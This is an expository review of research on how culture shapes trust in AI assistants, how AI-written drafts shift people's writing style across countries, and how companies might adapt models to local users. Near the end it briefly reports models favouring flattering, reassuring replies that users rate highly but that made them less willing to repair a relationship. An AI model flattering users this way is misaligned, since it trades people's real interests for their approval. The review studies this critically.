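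Agrawal and colleagues found that Indian participants held an AI adviser more responsible for the outcome than OECD participants did, rating its responsibility at about 4.5 versus 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The Indians also held the AI's programmers and sellers more responsible. Both groups rated their own responsibility equally, at nearly 6, so the Indians assigned more responsibility to others without assigning less to themselves. Drawing on Hofstede, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist culture spread responsibility over everyone who contributed. This is plausible, but they did not measure participants' collectivism.

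### A 20-country survey and its reference country

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports a broader study of 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 short scenarios and rated, from 0 to 5, how likely they would be to trust an algorithm and recommend it. Half the scenarios had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and half had high stakes, such as hiring someone or deciding which patient to treat first.

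People trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low. Those who knew more statistics trusted algorithms more than others did in low-stakes scenarios, but less in high-stakes ones. A short explanation of the algorithm's method made no difference on its own, perhaps because it contained phrases like "clustering learning methods" that few readers would understand.

The researchers compared countries with Armenia, the first in alphabetical order, and concluded that only three, all highly industrialised, showed less trust.

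| Country | Trust compared with Armenia | Standard error | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −0.235 | 0.061 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | −0.158 | 0.076 | Yes |
| Czech Republic | −0.147 | 0.087 | No |
| Cameroon | −0.142 | 0.087 | No |
| Vietnam | −0.140 | 0.097 | No |
| Australia | −0.123 | 0.102 | No |
| United States | −0.118 | 0.058 | Yes |

Four countries had lower trust estimates than the United States but did not count as less trusting, because their estimates were less precise. They include Cameroon and Vietnam, which undermines the pattern of lower trust in industrialised countries. Of the seven, only Japan stands out clearly. The differences are also small. Turkey and Japan, the highest and lowest of the 20 countries, were 0.40 points apart, while each extra point of familiarity with AI, data and algorithms (also rated from 0 to 5) went with 0.55 points more trust.

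These results give little support to an explanation based on Hofstede's dimensions. Japan and the United States, two of the three countries singled out for low trust, are far apart on the older scores for both individualism and uncertainty avoidance. The study also recruited through social media, and its participants averaged 26 years old, so the figures describe young internet users more than national populations. Because the analysis allowed only the average level of trust to vary by country, it can't show whether high stakes had the same effect in Japan as in Nigeria.

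Differences in wealth and schooling fit some of the evidence better. *WEIRD institutions and consumers' perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* reports that people in countries with higher incomes and more education are less willing to trust AI. That would fit the low Japanese and American scores, and the division between richer and poorer countries in the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. It doesn't fit the drone game, in which participants from mostly rich countries rated the AI as more capable than Indian participants did. A correlation across countries also can't separate the effect of income from the effect of exposure to AI.

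### What people want from AI

All these studies asked about AI systems as researchers had designed them, but Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked people to imagine an ideal one. Their theory distinguishes two ways of seeing oneself. In an *independent* view, a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them. In an *interdependent* view, the person and the surroundings are connected, and each acts on the other. They predict that people with an independent view will want an AI that stays under control in the background, while people with an interdependent view will be more comfortable with an AI that takes part in social life and has some influence of its own.

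The team surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one future AI, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and then chose between pairs of descriptions.

| The ideal AI... | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
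| Takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These differences are large. The Chinese participants also thought it more important to feel connected with AI, and less important to control it. The African American participants' answers to most of these questions fell between those of the other two groups, which a study that treated Americans as a single culture would not have shown.

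The evidence that cultural values explain these differences is weaker than the evidence that the differences exist. In a pilot study, Ge and colleagues showed people pictures of a person and the environment with arrows of different sizes between them, and asked which showed the ideal relationship. Chinese participants were more likely to want the environment to influence the person. But a different group of people described their ideal AI, so the researchers couldn't check whether those with a more interdependent view wanted a more autonomous AI. The theory behind the study is closely related to individualism and collectivism, so the study is probably the best support in this group for a Hofstede-style explanation, though it still needs both measurements from the same people.

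The Chinese sample was also unusual. It was 70% male and about nine years younger on average than the European American one, and a third of the people recruited had failed the attention checks. Ge and colleagues illustrate their theory with Japanese attitudes to robots, including a film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman. Yet Japanese participants in the experiment with GPT-4o reacted badly to a more humanlike design. Chinese and Japanese users may differ, or people may like an imagined companion more than the chatbot they get. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had planned to include China, but OpenAI's model was not accessible there.

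Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, used a much larger survey from 2023 of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. The table shows how many agreed they would use AI in each of four roles.

| Role | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to help with day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot for a minor mental health problem | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
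| Teacher for one's child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Doctor who makes a diagnosis | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Yankouskaya and colleagues describe the order of the four roles as robust, but it might depend partly on the wording. The "companion" helps with everyday tasks, which sounds more like a secretary than a friend, and the mental health problem is described as minor. Asking about an AI friend for lonely people, or an AI doctor for a minor rash, could have changed the order.

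The gap between countries stayed close to 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for gender, loneliness, anxiety, optimism, life satisfaction and trust in online information. Even so, their figures imply that country accounted for only about 8% of the remaining variation in answers. Trust in online information made a large difference within countries. About 30% of people with low trust would accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor, compared with 55% of those with high trust. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise cites a study in which age, sex and education were strongly related to attitudes to AI, while national culture was secondary. It also notes that direct comparisons of what people in different cultures want from AI are still scarce.

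### Large differences within the West

Some of the widest gaps are between neighbouring Western countries. In November 2025, *From Chatbots to Confidants* surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries on whether they had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. The share who had was 59.0% in the United Kingdom, 49.0% in Spain, 31.5% in the United States, 29.2% in Italy, 24.6% in Germany, 20.8% in the Netherlands and 20.2% in France.

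Some of this difference comes from who was sampled rather than from nationality. The British sample had only 312 people, and 45% of them were aged 25 to 34, compared with 12% of the French sample. Breaking down each country's results by age shows how much age affects the comparison.

| Age | United Kingdom, users | France, users |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 8 of 8 | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| 25–34 | 117 of 140 (84%) | 60 of 113 (53%) |
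| 35–44 | 44 of 63 (70%) | 45 of 138 (33%) |
| 45–54 | 10 of 26 (38%) | 33 of 211 (16%) |
| 55–64 | 4 of 29 (14%) | 17 of 219 (8%) |
| 65 and over | 1 of 45 (2%) | 13 of 204 (6%) |

If both countries had the age mix of the whole survey, these rates would give about 39% in the United Kingdom and 21% in France. That shrinks the gap from 39 percentage points to 18. British participants also had higher social status and were more often married, so adjusting for these differences might shrink the gap further. The rates for some age groups come from very few people.

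Among people who used chatbots for support, British and American users gave the highest ratings for trust, benefits and intention to use, and Dutch users gave the lowest. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.30 in the United Kingdom and 3.49 in the Netherlands. After the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, country explained 4% to 6% of the remaining variation. Users over 65 tended to give lower ratings, and users who were religious, married or of high social status tended to give higher ones.

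The researchers suggest several reasons for the high British figures, including long waits for mental health care and stigma about seeking it. They add that chatbots may work better in English. If so, part of the gap between English-speaking and continental countries comes from the models and could disappear as they improve in Dutch and Italian. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that a finding about British users holds in France just because both samples count as WEIRD.

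### From opinions to results

None of the studies above measured whether an assistant helps its users, which is what matters most to someone using one to pass an exam or run a shop. The drone game recorded whether people followed advice, but its options had no clearly correct answer, so following the advice was neither a success nor a mistake. The trust game recorded how much money people risked on the chatbot, not how much it helped them.

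Measuring exam marks or shop profits avoids the problems of comparing questionnaire answers between countries. In a field trial, researchers can randomly offer an assistant to half the pupils in a group of schools and compare their marks with those of the other half.

Average gains may differ between countries because people's opinions of an assistant can affect how many of them use it. Suppose an AI tutor raises the marks of pupils who use it by 0.3 standard deviations in both Ohio and Lagos. If 60% of the pupils offered it in Ohio use it, the average gain among those offered it is 0.18. If only 30% do so in Lagos, the average gain is 0.09. A trial that reported only these averages would make the tutor look half as effective in Lagos, even though its users gain as much there. Researchers should report how many people used the assistant, and how much, along with the effect of offering it.

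The benefit per user can also differ for reasons unrelated to attitudes. An AI tutor trained mostly on American material may explain topics that are not on a Nigerian exam. A shopkeeper may trust the advice to advertise online and follow it carefully, but gain nothing because her customers all live on the same street. Pupils with no other help after school might gain more than pupils who already have private tutors. In that case the effect would be larger outside the West, and a company that relied on Western results would underestimate it.

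A trial also has to compare the assistant with a sensible alternative. If some pupils in Lagos get two extra hours of supervised study a week with an AI tutor and others get nothing, the result combines the effect of the tutor with that of the extra hours. A third group that spends the same hours with a textbook would separate the two effects. The researchers could also ask all three groups for their opinions, and check whether the pupils who liked the tutor most also learned the most from it.

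## Measuring how AI drafts change the way people write

Researchers compare texts to find out whether an AI assistant changed how its users express themselves, since exam marks and shop profits show only whether it helped. They need four sets of texts, written with and without AI in each of two cultures. Without the unaided texts, a researcher who found that Indian and American emails written with AI were much alike couldn't tell whether the AI had made them so.

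The researchers then score the style of each text and how much of it came from the AI. *AI reliance* is the share of characters or words in the finished text that came from the AI. If 212 of an email's 400 characters came from suggestions, its reliance is 0.53. The *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that the writer accepted, is cruder because people can accept a suggestion and then delete it. Reliance can also miss important edits. Someone who cuts the only apology from an AI draft and adds nothing still scores 1, although the email's tone may be quite different.

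### Autocomplete in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) used this design with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. The researchers based the writing tasks on Hofstede's *onion model*, which he describes in an essay for BBVA OpenMind. The outermost layer of a culture is its symbols, such as words, dress and flags. Beneath it are heroes, the people a culture admires, and then rituals, such as greetings and ceremonies. Outsiders can see these three layers but may not understand what they mean to insiders. At the core are values, which researchers can only infer from how people act.

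Participants wrote about a favourite food (symbols), a favourite celebrity or public figure (heroes) and a favourite festival or holiday (rituals). For values, they wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The email task fits its category least closely, because the wording may reflect lessons in business English as much as the writer's values.

Everyone wrote in English. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey whenever they paused, which they could accept by pressing a key. The others wrote without AI suggestions.

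| Average per task | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| AI reliance | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Time without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Agarwal and colleagues report in their abstract greater efficiency gains for Americans than for Indians, but the completion times don't show this. Indian participants finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, and the difference was not significant. Americans showed the larger gain only when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they had accepted. This calculation penalises people for accepting suggestions. Someone who writes 0.4 words a second scores 0.2 after accepting two suggestions and 0.1 after accepting four at the same speed.

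The team also concluded that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They tested this gap by resampling their data 100 times and treating the 100 results as new observations. The spread of those results implies that the gap's standard error is about 6 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

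The difference in reliance is better supported. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tasks for 149 new participants and found a reliance of 0.440 among Indians and 0.177 among Americans. Reliance averaged 0.238 among participants who saw a chart of the AI's supposed values before they wrote and 0.364 among those who didn't. In both countries, the group that saw the chart relied on the AI less. Everyone in this study had AI suggestions, so it can't show how the suggestions changed anyone's style.

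### American style or the model's style

*Homogenisation* means that texts by different people become more alike. To measure it, Agarwal and colleagues had a model convert each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays from the same country also became more alike.

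Another test used a simple classifier to predict each author's country from their essay. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it. On the leave emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than always guessing "India", since 55% of the people writing with AI were Indian. So the emails lost most of what had distinguished them by country, even though they contained no festivals or dishes that would identify where the author was from.

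These results show that the two groups' writing converged, but not that Indians moved towards Americans. To find the direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays by Indians using AI with essays by Americans writing alone. These essays were 0.22 standard deviations more similar than when neither group used AI. When Americans used AI and Indians wrote alone, the increase was 0.12. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI moves Indians towards Americans more than the other way round. However, they didn't test the difference between the two increases. The Indians also used more AI text, so they would probably have moved further even if each suggestion had affected both groups equally.

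The range of vocabulary gives some support to their interpretation. Without AI, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did. With AI, the Indians repeated words about as little as the Americans, whose repetition had not changed.

The essays offer suggestive but thin evidence. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and three essays by Indians using AI named sushi as the writer's favourite food, but none by Indians writing without AI did. Its first festival suggestion was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly changed (3 of 24 without AI, 5 of 36 with it). Agarwal and colleagues found that essays about Diwali lost details such as worship and firecrackers when people used AI, although the AI-assisted example they print does mention fireworks.

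Both groups may have been moving towards the model's own style, which is closer to American writing than to Indian writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that Americans' writing changes too. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy users of the AI took no side nearly 70% more often, but people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more. The team also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many different directions, but all three models changed them in the same direction, towards a kind of text that none of the students had written.

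In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) examined 5.65 million articles with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. After ChatGPT's release, articles with signs of AI assistance became more similar to American articles, relative to other articles in the same journals. The increase was largest for countries whose languages are furthest from English, but it was small everywhere. By 2024 it had reached 0.4%, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The change may also benefit researchers in non-English-speaking countries, because journals have long favoured fluent English.

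Some of the convergence predates today's assistants. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to guess authors' native language from computational linguistics abstracts. The better model was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline had occurred by 2016–2022, when neural machine translation spread, and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Some features also moved away from native English. For instance, European authors began to use "the" and "a" less often, as East Asian authors had before.

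### Direct and indirect drafts in Japan and the United States

If writers move towards whatever style the AI offers, changing that style should change the direction they move. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

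Each participant wrote three emails in their own language to a superior: one asking for leave at short notice, one disagreeing with a plan and one refusing a project. They wrote the first email without AI help. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a complete AI draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was direct (low-context) and the other indirect (high-context), and the researchers varied which situation and which draft came first.

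The researchers scored each email by counting markers of indirectness, such as hedges and rhetorical questions, and markers that soften an imposition, such as apologies, thanks and polite requests. They divided the total by the number of words and multiplied by 100, so an email of 120 words with nine markers scores 7.5. "I sincerely apologize, but would it be possible to wait?" contains at least three markers: an apology, an intensifier and a polite request.

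The score is closer to a count of polite formulas than a measure of how much a writer leaves unsaid. One bilingual coder counted the formulas, using English translations of the Japanese emails, and Sakai and colleagues report no results from a second coder. Automated checks made the coding consistent, but they can't establish that an apology carries the same weight in both languages.

When writing alone, Japanese participants scored higher than Americans, as expected. The table shows how far their scores then moved and how much of the finished email's wording came from each draft. The plus and minus signs follow from the averages for the two groups combined.

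| Writers | Shift with direct draft | Reliance | Shift with indirect draft | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | 0.869 | +0.23 | 0.904 |
| American | −0.53 | 0.945 | +4.90 | 0.937 |

In both countries, the direct draft made emails more direct and the indirect draft made them less direct. This rules out the possibility that the changes occurred only because people write differently by their second or third email.

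### Whether mismatched drafts are more disruptive

Each group's writing moved much further when the draft didn't match its culture, about 16 times as far for the Japanese and 9 times as far for the Americans. Sakai and colleagues conclude that AI drafts are more disruptive and have more influence when they don't fit the user's culture. But people who keep nearly all of a draft end up close to it wherever they started, so those who started further away move further.

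Suppose the direct draft scores 6 and the indirect draft scores 11. When writing alone, a Japanese employee scores 10.7 and an American scores 6.5. Both take 90% of their finished email from the draft and write the other 10% in their own style. The finished email then scores 0.9 × the draft's score + 0.1 × the writer's own score, so the shift from the writer's own score is 0.9 × the distance between those two scores.

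| Writer's own score | Draft's score | Finished email | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 10.7 | Direct, 6 | 6.47 | −4.23 |
| Japanese, 10.7 | Indirect, 11 | 10.97 | +0.27 |
| American, 6.5 | Direct, 6 | 6.05 | −0.45 |
| American, 6.5 | Indirect, 11 | 10.55 | +4.05 |

These invented writers treat every draft exactly the same way, yet the mismatched draft moves the Japanese writer 16 times as far as the matched draft does, and the American writer 9 times as far. The study's pattern can therefore arise without any special effect of mismatch.

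The statistical tests don't reveal one either. Sakai and colleagues found that the two drafts led to clearly different scores within each group, by 3.93 points for the Japanese (3.70 + 0.23) and 5.43 for the Americans (4.90 + 0.53). A further test found that the 1.50-point difference between the groups (5.43 − 3.93) was significant, which shows that the choice of draft mattered more for the Americans. In the invented example, each writer's emails differ by 4.5 points between the two drafts, so the same test would find no difference between the writers, despite the large shifts under mismatched drafts.

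If mismatched drafts had extra influence, people should have moved a larger *share* of the distance towards them. The study doesn't report that share, but its results on reliance hint at the opposite. Japanese participants relied less on the mismatched draft than on the matched one, and Americans relied on both about equally. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a blunt email to a superior carries more risk in Japan, which would give Japanese employees a reason to edit it.

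People's scores when writing alone also made little difference to the scores of their finished emails. For each extra point someone scored alone, their shift was 0.93 points lower, so their finished email scored only 0.07 points higher. Part of this is probably chance, because a person who happened to apologise a lot in the first email would tend to apologise less in the next one even without a draft.

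Many participants noticed the mismatch, or at least preferred the draft that suited their culture. Among the Japanese, 49% found the indirect draft more natural and 19% the direct one. The Americans' preference was weaker, with 30% favoring the direct draft, 22% the indirect one and 40% finding both equally natural. Nobody showed the finished emails to a boss, so it is unknown whether the shifts would have harmed a working relationship.

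### The choice of drafts and participants

The drafts were more extreme than most users would see. For each type of email, the researchers devised three situations and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write drafts from requests in English and in Japanese. They chose the situation with the widest gap between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring drafts, and used those two drafts. This is a sensible way to test whether drafts can shift style, but it exaggerates their usual effect.

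The results also leave out participants who didn't generate both drafts. Of the Japanese participants, 96.6% generated both, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. Some Americans who used neither said they wanted to write what they really felt or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The American figures therefore cover only people who were willing to use AI for such an email, who may also be the most willing to leave a draft unchanged.

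The Americans' lead over the Japanese in average shift shrinks or disappears once the excluded people are counted. If those people would have written as they did alone, the average shift among everyone offered the mismatched draft would be about 3.1 points for the Americans (0.64 × 4.90) and 3.6 points for the Japanese (0.966 × 3.70). The American figure is somewhat too low, because some of those excluded did use one draft.

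### Which part of the finding transfers

Japanese and American employees each wrote in their own language, and both groups' emails moved strongly towards the AI's drafts, though not equally. A company that had seen only the American results would have been right to expect the same shift among Japanese users. This is only one pair of countries and one kind of email, but it is better evidence that the effect holds across cultures than two separate studies would be, because both groups had the same situations and translations of the same drafts.

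Findings about how much people rely on AI text seem to hold less well across cultures. Indians relied on it more than Americans did when both wrote in English, which is not the first language of most Indians. Japanese participants writing in Japanese relied on the drafts slightly less than Americans did, although they were much more likely to ask for a draft. The studies don't support a general rule that non-Western users rely more on AI.

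AI drafts can move writing towards different cultures' norms, depending on the tool. Agarwal and colleagues tested one model with its default style, so their finding that AI moves writing towards American norms may not hold for a tool that writes differently. Sakai and colleagues found that indirect drafts moved Americans towards a more Japanese style. The direct drafts that moved the Japanese participants were translations of text that models had written from English requests, and most employees in Osaka would not get drafts made this way. The average scores of all 54 candidate drafts show how much the default style varies.

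| Model | English request | Japanese request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

All three models wrote less directly when asked in Japanese. GPT-5.5's Japanese drafts scored lower on directness than Claude's English ones, so if two colleagues in Osaka use different assistants, their emails could change in different ways.

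## Adapting an assistant to a culture

A company whose assistant doesn't suit people in Osaka or Lagos can tell the model which country to answer for, have it answer in the local language, train it further on local text or ratings, or switch to a locally built model. All four methods treat everyone in a country alike, although most of the variation in values is within countries. The company can also ask each user what they want.

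### Naming the country

Cultural prompting takes one sentence and no training. It relies on knowledge that the model has but doesn't use without a cue in the request. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers orange, but if the question mentions Japan, it answers green, the colour of most pumpkins there.

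The best-known early test is in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). The researchers asked five OpenAI models ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The answers produce two scores, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values, which place each country and model on a map. The researchers first asked the questions without naming a country, then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

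With no country named, all five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of the country's people in 71% of countries, and GPT-4 Turbo's in 81%. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from people's real answers.

| Country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
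| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming Finland in the instruction could improve almost nothing, because GPT-4o's default answers already nearly matched the Finnish average. But the distance of 2.43 with Finland named is well above the average for named countries, so GPT-4o imitates Finns less accurately than it imitates most other nationalities. A company could avoid making answers worse by testing the instruction separately for each country and leaving it out where it doesn't help.

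Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open models. A simple instruction naming the country reduced the average distance for all five, by 29% (Llama 4) to 56% (Llama 3.3). They then had software try many wordings of the instruction on some countries and tested the best wording on others. The best version of this search cut Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82, but Llama 3.3 did worse with it (1.35) than with the simple instruction (0.97).

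The final test used new countries but the same ten questions the software had been tuned on, so the improvement may not extend to other questions, let alone to requests for advice. Cultural prompting also did less well on Hofstede's questionnaire, where it moved models' answers further from the published scores for France.

### Answering in the local language

A request in Japanese might bring out Japanese knowledge and values, because Japanese speakers wrote most of the text in that language. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this idea in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with questions such as which of two names was more likely "here". They compared requests in those languages with English requests that began by saying where the user lived. The share of correct answers was usually at least 10 percentage points higher for the English requests. The gap was 35 points for the small version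 of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for a larger one. Adding one local word, such as a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

Language models tended to show more cultural knowledge in English than in other languages in *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about people from different countries eating, dressing or reading. For example, a request in English about a Chinese person's dinner produced Peking duck, while the Arabic version produced rice and grilled meat.

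When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test of social norms in the languages of 16 societies, the models' estimates varied more between societies, but their errors shrank by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the rating scale. In another test with four societies and four languages, the extra variation matched real differences better for two models but not for the other two, so an assistant whose answers differ more between countries has not necessarily adapted to them.

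The language of a prompt can also change assessments that should stay the same. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English. A bilingual user could therefore get different health advice depending on which language she types in.

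### Training on local text or ratings

Further training changes the model itself, so users don't have to mention their country. The model can learn about a culture from local text and learn which answers people there prefer from local ratings. The ratings are useful only if the rated replies express different values, as they did in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. But the participants in that survey judged replies to other people's requests, and they might judge replies to their own requests by different standards.

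Suitable data are scarce. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which creators from Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the total. Training on survey answers is an alternative, but *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* concludes that it only partly reduces the Western default.

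A company could also train the model to copy the advice that local people give each other. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, training Olmo 3, a small open model, on Reddit replies. The model's advice became about as varied as people's, but its support often turned into excuses and its criticism into cynicism. A group of 178 American raters ranked the retrained versions above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons. A local forum may be a poor source of advice even if it records local attitudes well.

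### How training narrows a model

Training on local preferences can make a model worse at serving local people who don't share them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, by Dierking and colleagues (October 2026), tested this with copies of three models. Each copy was trained to favour one end of a Hofstede dimension in everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, then tested on new questions. The tests measured each model's default answers and its *steerability*, the share of questions on which it could answer from either end when told to. These are the averages for Llama 3.1.

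| Stage | Chooses the favoured end by default | Recognises which answer fits each end | Follows instructions for both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After training towards one end | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After extra training in recognising both | 90% | 94% | 95% |

After one-sided training, a model that favoured collectivist answers would choose them even when a user explicitly asked for an individualist one. Its compliance with requests for the opposite view fell less when it answered in its own words, from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 7 means full compliance and 4 means a balanced answer. The last row of the table suggests that extra training can repair the problem fairly easily, but the questions in that training resembled the test instructions, so part of the recovery may come from practice.

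Minority views can disappear even when raters disagree. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions to imitate a population split 75 to 25. Under the strongest training, the model took the majority side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous ratings (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, it did so 70% of the time.

This happens because this kind of training magnifies small differences in reward. If every answer on one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other, full optimisation multiplies the odds that the model chooses the favoured side by at least e^(βΔ). β is larger when the training lets the model move further from its starting point. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 50, the multiplier is at least e⁵, or about 148, so a model that began evenly split would choose the favoured side more than 99% of the time after training.

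Companies train on many values at once, so these figures don't estimate what has happened to ChatGPT or Claude. Kumar and colleagues found a related narrowing in released models, though their figures concern the style of advice, not cultural values. Reassuring replies made up 27% of Olmo 3's advice before post-training and 74% after. The share was at least 91% for three leading commercial models, compared with 46% for people.

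A company that switched from American ratings to Japanese ones could replace one narrow default with another. Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer set a target mix of views and penalising the model for departing from it. In a preliminary test, this moved the model's answers closer to the target. Someone still has to choose the mix, and even the right overall mix doesn't ensure that each user gets the view that suits them.

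### Choosing a locally built model

A local developer can choose the training text, the raters and the rules, so its model might suit local users from the start. Some evidence supports this. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favour harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with the Chinese model Ernie Bot, finds that they have distinct outlooks, and argues that a cultural match between user and model matters in creative work.

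Other results suggest that a company that chooses a model by its country of origin may not get the values it expects. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of machine translation, cites an evaluation in which models grouped more by their developers' alignment methods than by country. DeepSeek's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire were also closer to the American scores than to the Chinese ones. A model chosen by origin may be less capable, and many countries have no locally built model to choose.

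### Asking the user

The assistant can ask the user how direct to be, or whether to give weight to her parents' views. Asking is the only one of the five methods that can serve two neighbours who disagree. Such disagreements can follow divisions such as sex and age. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) splits World Values Survey answers by these two traits and shows that the most common answer to some questions differs between groups.

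People may skip the settings, not know what they want, or ask for something that serves them badly. American users rated flattering replies more highly even though those replies made them less willing to repair a relationship, so a user's preference for constant support shouldn't alone decide how the assistant responds. Long questionnaires would also annoy people. It is better for the assistant to ask one question during the conversation, when the answer would change its advice. This works only if the model can act on the answer, an ability that the one-sided training destroyed.

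### When a country label becomes a stereotype

Suppose an engineer writes, "I live in Jordan. My company has offered me a promotion that involves monthly travel. How should I negotiate?" The assistant infers her values from where she lives, and tells her to get her family's approval first and to decline if they are uneasy. But she lives alone, has never needed her family's approval for a job, and asked only how to negotiate.

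An assistant with accurate survey data about a country could still be wrong to assume that a user holds the majority view. Suppose 70% of women in a country would put family approval first and 30% would put their careers first. If the second group is three times as likely to ask an assistant about a promotion, it makes up (0.3 × 3) ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or 56%, of the women who ask. An assistant that assumed the majority view would then be wrong about most of them.

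Veselovsky and colleagues found signs of stereotyping when they had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories. Including the user's country in the prompt made the versions more alike. The small Gemma 2 model's score on a similarity scale rose from 0.337 to 0.368, although GPT-4o's rise from 0.317 to 0.324 could be due to chance. A model judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named a country.

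They then tried *steering*, which changes the model's internal activity instead of the request. They record this activity for requests with and without cultural context, calculate the average difference, and add it to the model's activity while it answers. Steered stories were as varied as those with no country named, and less stereotyped. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that steering improves answers even when the prompt already names the culture. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have, and steering towards Jordan still treats all Jordanians alike.

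### Comparing the spread of answers

Stereotyping may not show up in an average. In the invented example below, 100 people and two assistants rate whether a wife should keep her job, from 1 (she should leave it) to 5 (she should keep it).

| Answer | People | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
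| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.61 | 0.45 | 1.52 |

Both assistants match the average exactly, but 60% of A's answers would have to change to match the people's, compared with 10% of B's. Real models tend to resemble A. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' answers for a named country fell short of that country's position and varied much less than people's.

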